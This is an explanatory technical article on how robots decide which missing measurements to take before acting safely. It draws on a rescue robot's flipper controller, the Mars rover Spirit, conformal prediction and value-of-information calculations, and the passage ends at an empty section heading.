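# Active sensing for safety-critical robot decisions: which missing measurements to take before acting

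## Acting safely when measurements are missing

Active sensing means choosing what to measure, or moving in order to measure, instead of using only the data that happen to arrive. It matters most when a robot must choose an action with a missing measurement, meaning that it has no usable sensor value for a quantity that determines whether the action is safe. Rescue robots, planetary rovers, and indoor robots working around furniture that people often move all face this problem.

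A tracked rescue robot in a damaged building may reach a puddle that its laser scanner can't measure. The water reflects the beam away, so the cells over the puddle stay empty in the robot's elevation map, a grid of the terrain heights around it. The water may hide flat concrete, a step or a hole. The robot climbs with flippers, short auxiliary tracks that it can raise and lower, and a flipper posture that suits flat concrete may tip it over at the edge of a hole. *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2016) describes a controller for such situations. The controller estimates the probability that each flipper posture is safe and compares it with a safety threshold, the lowest probability at which the robot may act. In one of the paper's examples, the safest posture has a probability of about 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, so the robot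 stops.

The robot could still act, using the posture that looks best on average. Earlier controllers from the same group did this even when that posture's expected result was negative.

The robot could also act cautiously, for example by backing off and looking for a way around. But *Estimation Procedures for Robust Sensor Control* (Hager and Mintz, 2013), a paper that dates from the 1980s, observes that a robot which accepts its data passively often has to act conservatively to allow for errors and gaps, and that its performance suffers in the long run. Sometimes no cautious action is available. On the rescue robot, a human operator sets the speed and direction and the software controls only the flippers, so the software cannot choose a detour.

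The robot could instead take the missing measurement by reaching into the water with its arm and touching the bottom. Pecka and colleagues admit that this is slow, and the time counts against measuring, as does any energy use, risk or lost opportunity.

The last option is for the robot to hand the decision or the controls to a person. But the operator may not see any further into the puddle than the laser does, and the flippers were automated because steering them by hand took too much of the operator's attention.

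### State, belief and the decision loop

Roboticists call the facts about a robot and its surroundings that determine what an action will do the *state*. For the rescue robot, these include the terrain heights, its speed and tilt, the angles of its flippers and the currents in its motors. The robot rarely knows the whole state, so it relies on a *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given what it has measured. Suppose that before the arm moves, the robot assigns a 70% probability to a flat floor, 20% to a step and 10% to a hole. One touch that finds solid ground just below the surface shifts most of the probability towards the flat floor, but some stays on the hole, which could begin a hand's breadth further on. The robot needs these probabilities as well as a best guess to plan its sensing. *Ergodic Exploration of Distributed Information* (2017) makes this point about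 mobile sensors in general, where the planner uses the belief before the sensor moves to work out how much information a reading should provide.

The robot's belief draws on two kinds of sensors. Exteroceptive sensors, such as lasers and cameras, measure the robot's surroundings, including ground it has not reached yet. Proprioceptive sensors, such as tilt sensors, joint encoders and motor-current meters, measure the robot's own body. Smoke, water and obstructions leave gaps in exteroceptive data. Proprioceptive sensors almost always return a value, but they provide information about the ground only once the robot is on it. Pecka and colleagues note that other researchers have flown helicopters using only proprioceptive sensors, which often works in the air as long as there is nothing to avoid. They argue that a ground vehicle needs both kinds.

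At the puddle, their controller checks the safety of every posture. If at least one passes the threshold, the robot takes the passing posture with the best expected result and drives on. If none passes, the robot stops, picks an empty cell of the elevation map, measures its height with the arm, updates the estimates and checks again. If every posture still fails once the arm has measured all the empty cells, the robot asks the operator to take over the flippers.

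The paper includes a photograph of the arm inspecting underwater terrain, but the researchers compared ways to choose the next cell using recorded terrain data, hiding heights they already knew and revealing them one at a time. Much of the evidence on active sensing similarly comes from ground robots, and often from simulation or replayed recordings.

The loop can go wrong at any step. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera-based work, notes that a system may misjudge which evidence it needs, choose an unsuitable sensing action, misestimate what an observation is worth, or be unable to carry out the action. At the puddle, the robot might measure depth when the real danger is slippery mud, or choose a cell that its arm cannot reach.

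### Irreversible actions, and the rover Spirit

How much certainty a robot should want before acting depends on whether it can take the action back. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, give a definition that makes this relative to the robot's own abilities. Let $s$ be the state before an action and $s'$ any different state that the action can lead to. The action is irreversible when, for every such pair,

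$$s \notin \mathrm{Reach}_{A_{\mathrm{rev}}}(s'),$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}_{A_{\mathrm{rev}}}(s')$ is the set of states that the robot can get to from $s'$ with its reversible actions. In plain words, the robot has no way back by its own means. Their example is a repair robot at an uncrewed lunar outpost that pulls a module out of an energized power unit and so ruins the connector. A human crew could replace the connector. The robot cannot, so for the robot the action is irreversible. A wrong assumption before a reversible action, they argue, costs only a limited amount of time, and a robot can often afford to try and see. Before an irreversible action it should know.

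NASA's Mars rover Spirit is the standard case of a vehicle that drove into terrain and could not get back out. In spring 2009, Spirit was driving south beside a low plateau when its wheels "broke through a crusty surface and churned into soft sand hidden underneath", as NASA reported the following January. By 6 May it was stuck, at a site the team called Troy. It had only five working wheels because the sixth had failed in 2006. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California prepared to rehearse an escape on Earth, and a picture in NASA's *Test Rover Sinks into Prepared Soil* (2009) shows them deliberately driving a second rover into soft soil until it sank. Another of Spirit's wheels failed in November. In January 2010, after months of attempts to free the rover, NASA declared it a stationary science platform.

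Spirit could no longer drive out of the patch of ground where it had stopped, and it was tilted slightly to the south, while the winter sun on that part of Mars stays in the northern sky. NASA expected that at this angle the solar panels would probably not collect enough power to keep the rover in contact with Earth through the winter, so the team planned to use its last possible drives to improve the tilt by a few degrees. Spirit last communicated on 22 March 2010, and NASA stopped trying to reach it the following year. The project was hardly a failure, since the rover had by then far outlived its planned three-month mission.

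Spirit's missing measurement was harder to detect than the puddle's. An empty cell in an elevation map is easy to find, but at Troy the cameras returned a complete image of the surface, with no gap to indicate that the strength of the ground underneath was unmeasured. A darker layer covered the soft soil, and a NASA caption to a picture taken before the rover arrived describes the site as inconspicuous.

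Troy also shows why it is difficult to sort actions into reversible and irreversible ones beforehand. Driving forward looks reversible, since a rover can normally back up. In the model that Huang and colleagues use, a reversible action whose conditions turn out to be false simply aborts and leaves everything as it was. Spirit's drive instead left the rover stuck. Whether a drive is reversible can depend on the quantity that the robot has not measured.

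### Active sensing

Researchers trace active sensing to the wider idea of active perception, which the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy set out in 1988. She described it as a problem of "intelligent control strategies applied to the data acquisition process", in which the next reading depends on how the system interprets the data it already has. *Revisiting active perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2017) cites an earlier doctoral dissertation by Tenenbaum, who worked on the early mobile robot Shakey, in which a computer adjusted its own camera to suit the task. Barrow and Popplestone had also suggested that a machine could walk around an object or prod it to resolve an ambiguity, but they offered no method.

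*Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (Bajcsy, 1989) distinguishes active sensing from the use of active sensors. Engineers call radar and sonar active sensors because they emit a signal and measure what returns. Active sensing means choosing what to measure, and it does not require a sensor that emits a signal. A camera that only receives light is used for active sensing when the robot points it somewhere for a reason. The rescue robot's laser emits light, but it is not used for active sensing when it sweeps the same arc every few seconds regardless of what the robot needs to know.

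Li and colleagues judge whether sensing is active by why the robot acts. A robot following a route constantly receives new images as a by-product of moving. Its sensing becomes active when it chooses an action partly for the evidence it expects to get, and then uses that evidence in a later estimate or decision. In 2007, two years before Troy, the rover Spirit was driving backwards and dragging a front wheel, which ploughed up bright soil that turned out to be nearly pure silica. This was one of the mission's main discoveries, but it did not come from active sensing, since Spirit was dragging the wheel only because it had broken.

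A robot cannot measure some quantities without touching the object. Bajcsy argued that, unless a robot already knows a good deal about the objects in front of it, it generally cannot tell by looking whether two touching objects will separate, so it has to pull on them. She also asked whether a system needs more data and whether it has the resources to collect them. Hager and Mintz turned this into a calculation that penalized the robot both for an estimate outside a stated tolerance and for the samples it had taken, and they looked for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty. They also noted that deciding after each reading whether to stop is more efficient than fixing the number of readings in advance, though the stopping rule is harder to work out.

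### Measuring to decide and measuring to map

Much of the research on active sensing aims to produce a good map, which is a different aim from that of the robot at the puddle. *Adaptive Robotic Information Gathering via Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes* (2023) describes active mapping, in which the robot goes where its model of the environment is most uncertain. Researchers score the finished map by how closely it matches the truth, counting errors everywhere on the map.

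A robot can make a decision without measuring most of what it doesn't know. If the rescue robot is going to cross the left side of the puddle, the depth on the right side may not matter. If two possible depths call for the same flipper posture, the robot has no reason to find out which is correct. The arm therefore stops measuring as soon as one posture passes the threshold, even though some cells in the map are still empty.

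*Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of aiming a camera mounted on the end of a real mobile robot's arm. One version of the software aimed the camera wherever the map was most uncertain. Another used the same measure of uncertainty but weighted each part of the map by its relevance to the planned path. With each version, the robot drove three loops in each of three indoor scenes. It finished the open scene without a collision using either version. In the two cluttered scenes, which had blind corners and hidden obstacles, it collided in all six loops with the first version and in none with the second.

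Among the L-shaped walls, 97.4% of the space that the map-driven version marked as occupied was actually occupied, against 71.4% for the path-weighted version. However, the map-driven version found only 28.4% of the obstacles, while the path-weighted version found 73.0%. Part of that gap arises because the researchers wiped the map after every collision, while successful runs kept adding to theirs. The collision results do not depend on this scoring, though three loops per scene is a small sample. A cruder method, which pointed the camera at the spot the robot would reach in eight seconds, also did fairly well. It got the robot through the cluttered office safely, although the robot collided every time among the L-shaped walls.

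### Three reasons for uncertainty

Even a well-chosen measurement helps only if measuring can reduce the kind of uncertainty the robot faces. *Adaptive Robotic Information Gathering via Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes* follows the usual division into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from unknown model parameters and scarce data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise. For a robot about to act, distinguishing three kinds of uncertainty is more useful because each calls for a different response.

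If a value simply hasn't been measured yet, like the depth of the puddle, the robot can measure it. If the readings are noisy, it can take several to improve the estimate, but each extra reading takes time and energy.

The robot may also lack a model of what will happen when it acts. Pecka and colleagues trained their controller in a laboratory on a staircase and on obstacles made of wooden pallets. Even with every height under the water filled in, a robot trained this way may still not know how its tracks behave on slimy stone. To learn that, it needs trials on similar ground or a stand-in for it. In the summer of 2009, Spirit's engineers knew that the rover was in soft soil, and they used the sandbox to learn how a rover with five working wheels would move in such soil.

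Outcomes also depend on chance, since tracks can slip and ground can give way. Huang and colleagues build their lunar model around the fact that grasps and breaker resets sometimes fail even when all the conditions for them hold. By measuring beforehand, a robot can learn how often this happens but not whether a given attempt will fail. How much is unpredictable depends on the sensors, since a slip that looks random to one robot may be partly predictable to another that can gauge friction.

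Suppose that the best posture at the puddle fails one time in four because the robot slips, whatever the depth. The probability of a safe outcome is then at most 0.75, so if the threshold is 0.8, the robot can't proceed however many cells it touches. Pecka and colleagues' loop would still send the arm to every empty cell before calling the operator. A robot that could detect that the risk of slipping was the obstacle would call at once, or look for an action that slips less.

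## Estimating how safe each action is from incomplete data

At the puddle, the rescue robot needs to estimate how likely each flipper posture is to be safe without knowing the terrain heights under the water. Pecka and colleagues, who built the controller, derived these probabilities from recorded drives over other obstacles.

### The robot and its reward

The robot has two main tracks and four flippers. Its rotating laser takes three seconds to sweep the surroundings. The software sorts the laser returns into 5 cm cubes and keeps an area of 50 cm by 2 m around the robot. It then averages the heights in columns 10 cm square to produce an elevation map of 100 cells. These heights and the proprioceptive readings, which include the current posture, make up the state $x$.

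Each of the four flippers has an angle and a stiffness, so the controller would have to set eight quantities. The researchers noticed while driving that four flipper shapes and two levels of stiffness were enough for most terrain, so they reduced the choice to five preset configurations: an I-shape, a V-shape, an L-shape, and a soft and a hard U-shape. The V-shape is for flat ground.

The reward $r$ for using configuration $c$ in state $x$ is a weighted sum of three terms: a person's label of whether the configuration is permitted in that state, a penalty for steep pitch that might flip the robot over, and a penalty for rough motion measured by the accelerometers.

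### Learning a distribution of future reward

The controller learns by a version of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward an action will eventually bring. An operator first drives the robot over obstacles by hand while the software records the state and the operator's choice of configuration at regular intervals. After the drive, each recorded pair of state and configuration gets a reward, and the software estimates a number $q$ for each recorded moment $t$. This is the sum of the reward at that moment and all later rewards, with each further step multiplied by another discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It starts from $q^t = r^t$ and repeatedly applies

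$$q^t \leftarrow q^t + \alpha\left[r^t + \gamma \max_{c'} Q(c', x^{t+1}) - Q(c^t, x^t)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $Q(c,x)$ is the mean of the $q$ values for configuration $c$ in state $x$. The bracket compares the reward received, plus the best that the robot can expect from the next state, with what it had expected beforehand.

Ordinary Q-learning keeps only the mean $Q$ and picks the configuration with the highest one. But a configuration that always yields $q = 1$ has the same mean as one that yields 5 half the time and −3 the other half. Pecka and colleagues therefore keep the whole distribution $p(q \mid c, x)$. They treat a negative $q$ as unsafe, and they define the safety measure as the probability that $q$ is at least zero:

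$$S(c, \tilde{x}) = \int_0^\infty p(q \mid c, \tilde{x})\, dq.$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the part of the state that the robot has measured. The robot may use a configuration $c$ only if $S(c,\tilde{x})$ exceeds the safety threshold $\varepsilon$. The right threshold depends on how much worse a failure is than a delay.

In the paper's example where the robot has to stop, a block of heights in front of it is missing, and the five distributions of $q$ are wide. Even the best configuration has only about half of its probability above zero, so its $S$ is about 0.5, below the required $\varepsilon$ of 0.8.

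### Averaging over the missing heights

To get $p(q \mid c, \tilde{x})$, the robot has to marginalise, which means averaging its prediction over the possible values of the missing heights $\bar{x}$, weighted by their probability:

$$p(q \mid c, \tilde{x}) = \int p(q \mid c, \tilde{x}, \bar{x})\, p(\bar{x} \mid \tilde{x})\, d\bar{x}.$$

In the puddle example, the belief assigns a probability of 70% to a flat floor, 20% to a step and 10% to a hole. If the V-shape yields $q = 4$ on a flat floor and $q = -1$ on a step or a hole, the marginalised distribution has 70% of its probability at 4 and 30% at −1. Its mean of 2.5 looks safe, but $S$ is only 0.7, so the V-shape fails a threshold of 0.8.

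With dozens of missing cells, the robot can't list every possible terrain. Pecka and colleagues' preferred method uses a separate regression forest, or collection of decision trees, for each configuration. Each tree applies a sequence of tests on single values, such as whether the height in one cell exceeds a limit. During training, the software picks the tests that minimize the spread of $q$ within the two groups each test creates. Each sequence ends in a leaf, which stores a histogram of the $q$ values from the training examples that reached it. If the height needed for a test is missing, the software follows both branches and averages the histograms in all the leaves it reaches, weighted by how many training examples reached each leaf. It therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the terrain.

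These weights only approximate the ones in the formula. A measured height affects them only if the tree tests it on the way to those leaves. For example, a hole may be more likely if the ground slopes down steeply at the water's edge, but a tree that never tests the slope will give its leaves the same weights whether or not the ground is steep. Averaging over many trees should reduce this error.

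The researchers also tried Gaussian processes, which predict $q$ as a bell curve that widens where training data are scarce. When some inputs are uncertain, the exact prediction is no longer a bell curve, so they used moment matching, which replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance. This can distort the safety measure. In the V-shape example, the matched curve has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.3, which puts 86% of the probability above zero. The true figure is 70%, so the approximation would lead the robot to drive into the puddle. Moment matching can also underestimate safety. If $q$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and −4 otherwise, the matched curve gives an $S$ of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The Gaussian processes performed worse than the forests when the robot drove without using its arm, but the paper doesn't establish how much moment matching contributed.

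### The occlusion experiment

Pecka and colleagues tested how well each method handles missing heights by hiding known ones. They took hundreds of recorded robot states with complete elevation maps and labelled every configuration in every state as permitted or not. They then hid cells one after another, starting at the front of the robot, until the whole map was hidden. The success rate is the share of states in which the controller chose a permitted configuration. With nothing hidden, the forests reached about 97%.

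All the methods did about equally well until about 40% of the cells were hidden. These cells were far in front of the robot, where an obstacle seldom matters yet and the V-shape is usually still permitted. Beyond 40%, the success rate of the methods that filled the gaps by least-squares interpolation fell rapidly to roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The methods that marginalised did much better, and the forests did best.

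Interpolation does badly because the controller treats its guesses as measurements. It fits a surface through the known heights, fills the empty cells from that surface, and passes the completed map to the controller. At the puddle, it might fill in a flat floor. The V-shape would then get $q = 4$ with certainty and an $S$ of 1, despite the 30% probability of a step or a hole. With the whole map hidden, interpolation could produce only flat terrain, while the marginalising methods could still use the robot's tilt and motor currents, which carry some information about the ground it is already on.

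The experiment provides only limited evidence about safety. The controllers chose the configuration with the highest mean without applying the threshold, so the results show that marginalising leads to better choices, but not that an $S$ of 0.8 means a safe outcome four times in five. A person judged from the recorded state whether a choice was "permitted", and the robot did not try out each choice. The experiment also removed cells from front to back regardless of the terrain, whereas a real puddle removes the cells where the ground is low.

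Marginalising also does not correct a cell that holds a wrong value. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Prague department, compared a tracked robot's elevation map with the true terrain. The robot cannot see the ground beneath its body, so it fills that part of the map with heights measured earlier, which it shifts as it moves. When the tracks slip, the shift is wrong. The peak map error on a real pallet was five times the simulated one, and errors above 10 cm affected fifteen times as large a share of the cells.

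The same researchers drove a robot at a log hidden in tall grass. The laser measured the top of the grass, which dipped where the log lay, and a map-based controller treated the dip as a drop. It lowered the front flippers to descend, they slid under the log, and the robot got stuck. As with the soft soil at Troy, no map cell was empty, so there were no missing heights to marginalise over. A controller that used no map crossed the log just by keeping the body level and pushing the flippers down whenever the robot stopped moving. This was a single demonstration, but it shows why a safety estimate needs to allow for errors in the measured heights as well as for gaps.

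### What a negative q means

The safety measure also depends on treating a negative $q$ as unsafe. Pecka and colleagues say in a footnote that this assumes a high enough penalty for dangerous states and a discount factor far enough from one.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 at every ordinary step and −20 at a dangerous one, such as a hard fall that it survives. If the fall comes now and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the later discounted rewards add up to 9 and $q$ is −11, which correctly indicates danger. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the later rewards add up to 99, $q$ is +79, and the fall is wrongly treated as safe. But a lower discount factor also shrinks distant penalties. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall ten steps ahead contributes only about −7, so $q$ is +2.7 and the danger is missed. Raising the penalty to 28 would make $q$ negative.

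The opposite error is also possible. On a rough but harmless staircase, small penalties for bumpy motion could add up to a negative $q$, and the robot would stop unnecessarily.

Other researchers have worked out how large a penalty has to be for a related purpose. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), a robot that fails receives a penalty $C$ at every step from then on, and safe actions always have a higher value than unsafe ones if

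$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and $H^*$ is the number of steps within which an unsafe action must end in failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty must exceed about 1.9 if failure follows within ten steps, but about 193 if it can take fifty. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove for systems without randomness that some finite penalty always suffices, and that any larger one does too. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that very large ones may cause numerical trouble.

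Both results guarantee that the highest-ranked action is safe if any safe action exists. The flipper controller needs more than a correct ranking, because it uses zero as the dividing line between safe and unsafe actions. If every available configuration leads to a fall, the ranking doesn't help, and the robot has to recognise this from the sign of $q$. Massiani and colleagues point out that a system can be in this position well before it fails, in a state from which failure can no longer be avoided.

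The learning rule introduces another error. It adds the *mean* value of the next state to each $q$, which averages out chance events further ahead. A one-in-ten risk of tipping over two steps later lowers $q$ a little but may not appear as a one-in-ten probability that $q$ is negative. $S$ can then be too high even when the penalty is well chosen.

### Separating safety from reward

Later work from the group avoids the dividing line at zero. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) scored safety and reward separately because, they argue, it is usually unclear how to weight the two when adding them up. The robot had to learn to cross a wooden pallet, and its reward was the distance it travelled in 30 seconds. They assessed safety with a physics simulator, where a run counted as unsafe if the robot toppled, hit the ground or an obstacle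 hard, or struck something with a delicate part such as a sensor.

The learning algorithm searched for flipper policies that earned a high reward and kept at least 80% of simulated runs safe. It usually missed this safety target. The researchers attributed this to the complicated shape of the set of safe policies, which the algorithm's probability distributions could not represent well. Without the safety requirement, the share of safe runs dropped almost to zero, because the fastest way over the pallet involved hitting the ground too hard.

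The average therefore did not protect the real robot, so the researchers also required each policy to be safe in simulation before the robot ran it. This check was meant to be cautious, so that it might reject a safe policy but would never accept an unsafe one. One way to achieve this is to run the simulator with several values of an uncertain quantity, such as the grip of the tracks, and use the worst outcome. The researchers assumed the simulator was cautious enough but did not prove it. Its reward predictions were imperfect, since the best simulated policies scored 0.80 in simulation and 0.73 on the real robot. Two rounds of real-world learning then raised the score to 0.85.

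A decade later, Číhala and colleagues adapted this controller to a newer robot and tested it in ten crossings of a real pallet. It scored 0.64 on a scale up to 1 that combines shock, tilt and ground clearance, compared with 0.72 for the best map-based controller they tested.

### Conformal prediction

Neither 2016 paper tests calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Robotics researchers now often use conformal prediction for this, a method that uses a predictor's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. In the common "split" version, they train the predictor on one part of the data and record its errors on $n$ other examples, the calibration set. If they can accept a miss rate of $\delta$, they sort the errors and take the one in position

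$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

as the margin. With 99 calibration examples and $\delta = 0.2$, this is the 80th smallest error. The next error will then stay within the margin with a probability of at least 80%.

*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which applies the method to a robot that balances on a ball among moving obstacles, gives the reason. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases (all orderings of them are equally likely), its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The predictor needn't be accurate, because a poor one gets a wide margin.

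For the flipper controller, the error could be the amount by which the predicted $q$ exceeded the actual $q$. The robot would subtract the margin from its prediction and use a configuration only if the resulting lower bound was at least zero. The margins would have to account for the choice among five configurations, because the one with the highest predicted $q$ is often one whose $q$ was overestimated. Calibrating each configuration's margin at a miss rate of 0.04 keeps the chance that any of the five bounds fails to at most 0.2, but makes the margins wider.

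*Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (Muenprasitivej, Zhao and Chou, 2025) adds a safety margin to footholds chosen from an estimated elevation map. A Gaussian process estimates the terrain from sparse height measurements, and conformal prediction gives a margin $\mathcal{C}$ for the estimate's errors. If the robot can manage a height change of at most $\Delta h_{\max}$ between steps, the planner accepts a foothold only if the predicted change is at most $\Delta h_{\max} - \mathcal{C}$. The robot, the two-legged Digit, walked only in simulation.

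On one terrain, with a target of 85%, the true height fell within the margin 85.85% of the time. This dropped to 81.62% when an older planner chose the steps on the same terrain, perhaps because its footholds lay where the map was worse. The researchers also computed a tube around the body's planned motion that the robot should stay inside. It did so in 84.94%, 77.09% and 77.53% of cases on three terrains, though leaving the tube does not necessarily mean falling. The researchers had left out the mismatch between their simplified walking model and the full robot, so a guarantee about heights did not fully carry over to the walking.

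A guarantee for one step also weakens quickly over a walk. Muenprasitivej and colleagues multiply the probabilities for each step, so a guarantee of 85% per step falls to about 20% over ten steps. They treat the steps as independent because the robot measures its foot height anew each time, although map errors at neighbouring footholds may well be related. *Safe-Ballbot* describes dividing the allowed miss rate by the number of steps, which does not require independence. A guarantee of 85% over all ten steps then requires 98.5% at each step.

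Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) also used the method on a real robot in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. They predict from camera images where a person's joints will be, with a sphere around each predicted position, and the robot stops if its path could meet any sphere. They divide each prediction error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty before ranking it, so the spheres grow when the model is less sure. They put the probability of a dangerous failure at no more than $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, with 99.999% confidence, in tests where the person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. They call this necessary but not sufficient for their target industrial safety level.

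Thumm and colleagues also accept that exchangeability probably does not hold in situations that differ from the calibration data. They added a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and replaces them with earlier predictions. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage sometimes fell below the 90% target in unfamiliar scenes, partly because the software trimmed the regions so that the robot could still find a way through. A rescue robot calibrated on pallets and a laboratory staircase would face the same difficulty in a forest.

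Another approach is to trust the Gaussian process but act on its pessimistic estimates. *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (2026) certifies ground as safe only if the robot's highest plausible slip there is below a limit. The methods that used this certification had no safety violations in a test with abrupt changes of terrain, but the researchers had used the true slip values to set a key parameter, how fast slip can vary from place to place. A robot on new ground would have to rely on a cautious guess for that parameter.

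### Calibration when cells are missing

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all cases, so a bound can meet it and still perform poorly when measurements are missing. For example, if one state in ten is a puddle, a bound that holds in 88% of states on dry ground and only 10% of puddles holds in about 80% of states overall. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) found this pattern in experiments outside robotics, where coverage fell far below the target when the most important variable was missing, and fell further when others were missing too.

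That paper's remedy is to hide the same variables in the calibration data. At the puddle, the robot would take recorded states with complete maps, blank out the cells that are missing from its current map, and compute its margin from its errors on the resulting incomplete maps. Pecka and colleagues' occlusion data would suit this well, since they already consist of complete maps with cells removed.

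A guarantee for every possible pattern of gaps is much harder to get, because a map of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible patterns. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) notes that exact coverage for every pattern can make the margins too wide to be informative. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) obtained narrower margins by filling each gap several times with plausible values, then reweighting the calibration cases to correct for the filling.

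Coverage guarantees also depend on why the values are missing. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves coverage for each pattern only when values go missing completely at random, though coverage also held up in its simulations of other cases. Fan and colleagues claim a guarantee for general causes, but their weights have to capture how the cases with gaps differ from the rest. The laser loses cells over water, and water collects in low places, so the hidden ground is probably lower than dry ground with the same cells blanked out. Calibrating the robot for puddles would therefore require recording real puddles and measuring their depth.

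## When a measurement is worth its cost

A robot with a well-calibrated safety estimate must still choose whether to act on the estimate, hand over to the operator, or spend time on another measurement that might improve its decision. The value of information is the expected improvement from measuring first.

A simplified version of the puddle example shows how to calculate the value of a measurement. Suppose the water hides a hole with probability 0.2. Crossing safely gains the robot 10 points, falling in loses 100, and handing over to the operator loses 5. The points put time, damage and the operator's attention on a single scale. Without a measurement, the robot can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points from crossing and −5 from handing over, so it should hand over.

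### A safety threshold from costs

If $p$ is the probability that crossing is safe, crossing beats handover when

$$10p - 100(1-p) > -5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{95}{110} \approx 0.864.$$

For a gain $G$, a loss $L$ and a handover cost $H$, the threshold is $(L-H)/(L+G)$. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, call such a point the break-even value between two actions. The flipper controller's threshold of 0.8 for its safety measure would fit a loss of 65 points for a fall, and a threshold of 0.99 would fit a loss of 1,490.

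The threshold also depends on the alternative to crossing. If the operator were hard to reach and a handover carried a 50-point penalty, the robot should cross at any probability above 0.455.

### Perfect and imperfect readings

Let $\theta$ be the unknown state and $u(a,\theta)$ the payoff of action $a$ in that state. A perfect measurement reveals $\theta$ before the robot chooses, so its expected value is

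$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[u(a,\theta)\right].$$

Ronald Howard, whose 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* helped establish the idea, described this as the value of asking a clairvoyant. At the puddle, a robot with perfect knowledge would cross in 80% of cases and hand over in the other 20%, averaging 7 points, which is 12 more than the −5 it gets without measuring. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the same figure is the expected loss from acting without knowing the truth. Here, handing over wastes 15 points when the floor is flat, which is 80% of the time, so the expected loss is 12 points. No sensor can be worth more than that, so the robot can rule out any measurement that costs more than 12 points before modelling the sensor.

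A real sensor returns a result $z$ that only shifts the probabilities. Its expected value is

$$\mathrm{EVSI} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,\theta) \mid z\right]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[u(a,\theta)\right],$$

and subtracting the expected cost of the measurement gives the net gain. Suppose the robot's sensor detects 90% of holes and gives a false alarm on 5% of flat floors. It reads clear in 78% of cases, and a clear reading raises the probability of safety from 0.8 to 0.76/0.78, or 0.974. The robot then crosses. An alarm lowers the probability to 0.18, and the robot hands over. On average it gets 4.5 points, so the reading is worth 9.5.

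The value of any single result is how much better the best action after it is than the action the robot would have taken anyway. If no result would change the action, the measurement is worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removes. For example, if the probability of a hole were 0.7, a clear reading would raise the probability of safety from 0.3 to 0.8. Despite this large change in belief, the robot would hand over regardless of the reading, because 0.8 is still below the 0.864 threshold.

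| Probability of a hole | Best action without a reading | Value of one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Cross | 0 |
| 0.02 | Cross | 0.98 |
| 0.136 | Either | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | Hand over | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | Hand over | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | Hand over | 0 |

The reading is most valuable when the robot is undecided, and has no value when the probability of a hole is below about 0.009 or above 0.6. A robot that misjudges the initial probability may therefore skip a valuable measurement or take a useless one. Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that initial probabilities often hardly matter after plenty of data has been collected, but can be critical in deciding whether to collect any data at all.

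### When to take another reading

Suppose that each reading costs 1 point and that the errors of different readings are independent. After one clear reading, the robot could cross and expect 7.18 points. A second reading would give an alarm about 7% of the time. An alarm would lower the probability of safety to 0.68 and make the robot hand over. If the robot has to decide right after the second reading, that reading is worth about 1.46 points, which is more than it costs, so the robot should take it.

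Two clear readings raise the probability of safety to 0.997. An alarm on the third would lower it only to 0.953, and the robot would still cross, so a third reading alone is worth 0. Taking both a third and a fourth could change the decision, because two alarms would lower the probability to 0.53. But this would happen only about once in 200 times, and the pair is worth about 0.18, far less than it costs.

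The same effect matters more if the first reading is an alarm. One clear reading afterwards would raise the probability of safety from 0.18 to 0.68, which is too low to justify crossing, so a robot that looks only one reading ahead would hand over. But two clear readings would raise the probability to 0.95. Reading again, and then once more if the result is clear, is worth 1.68 and costs 1.25 on average, so the robot would be handing over too early.

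Raiffa and Schlaifer also limit how many readings to consider, because extra readings can't be worthwhile if they cost more than the expected loss that would remain without them. At the puddle, one reading cuts the expected loss from 12 points to 2.5. Each reading costs 1 point, so a plan with a fixed number of readings should consider at most two more. The net gain is 8.50 points for one reading, 8.64 for two and 8.38 for three. It rises to 9.27 if the robot takes two readings and adds a third only when they disagree. Hager and Mintz saw this advantage in deciding after each reading whether to stop.

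### Readings that share an error

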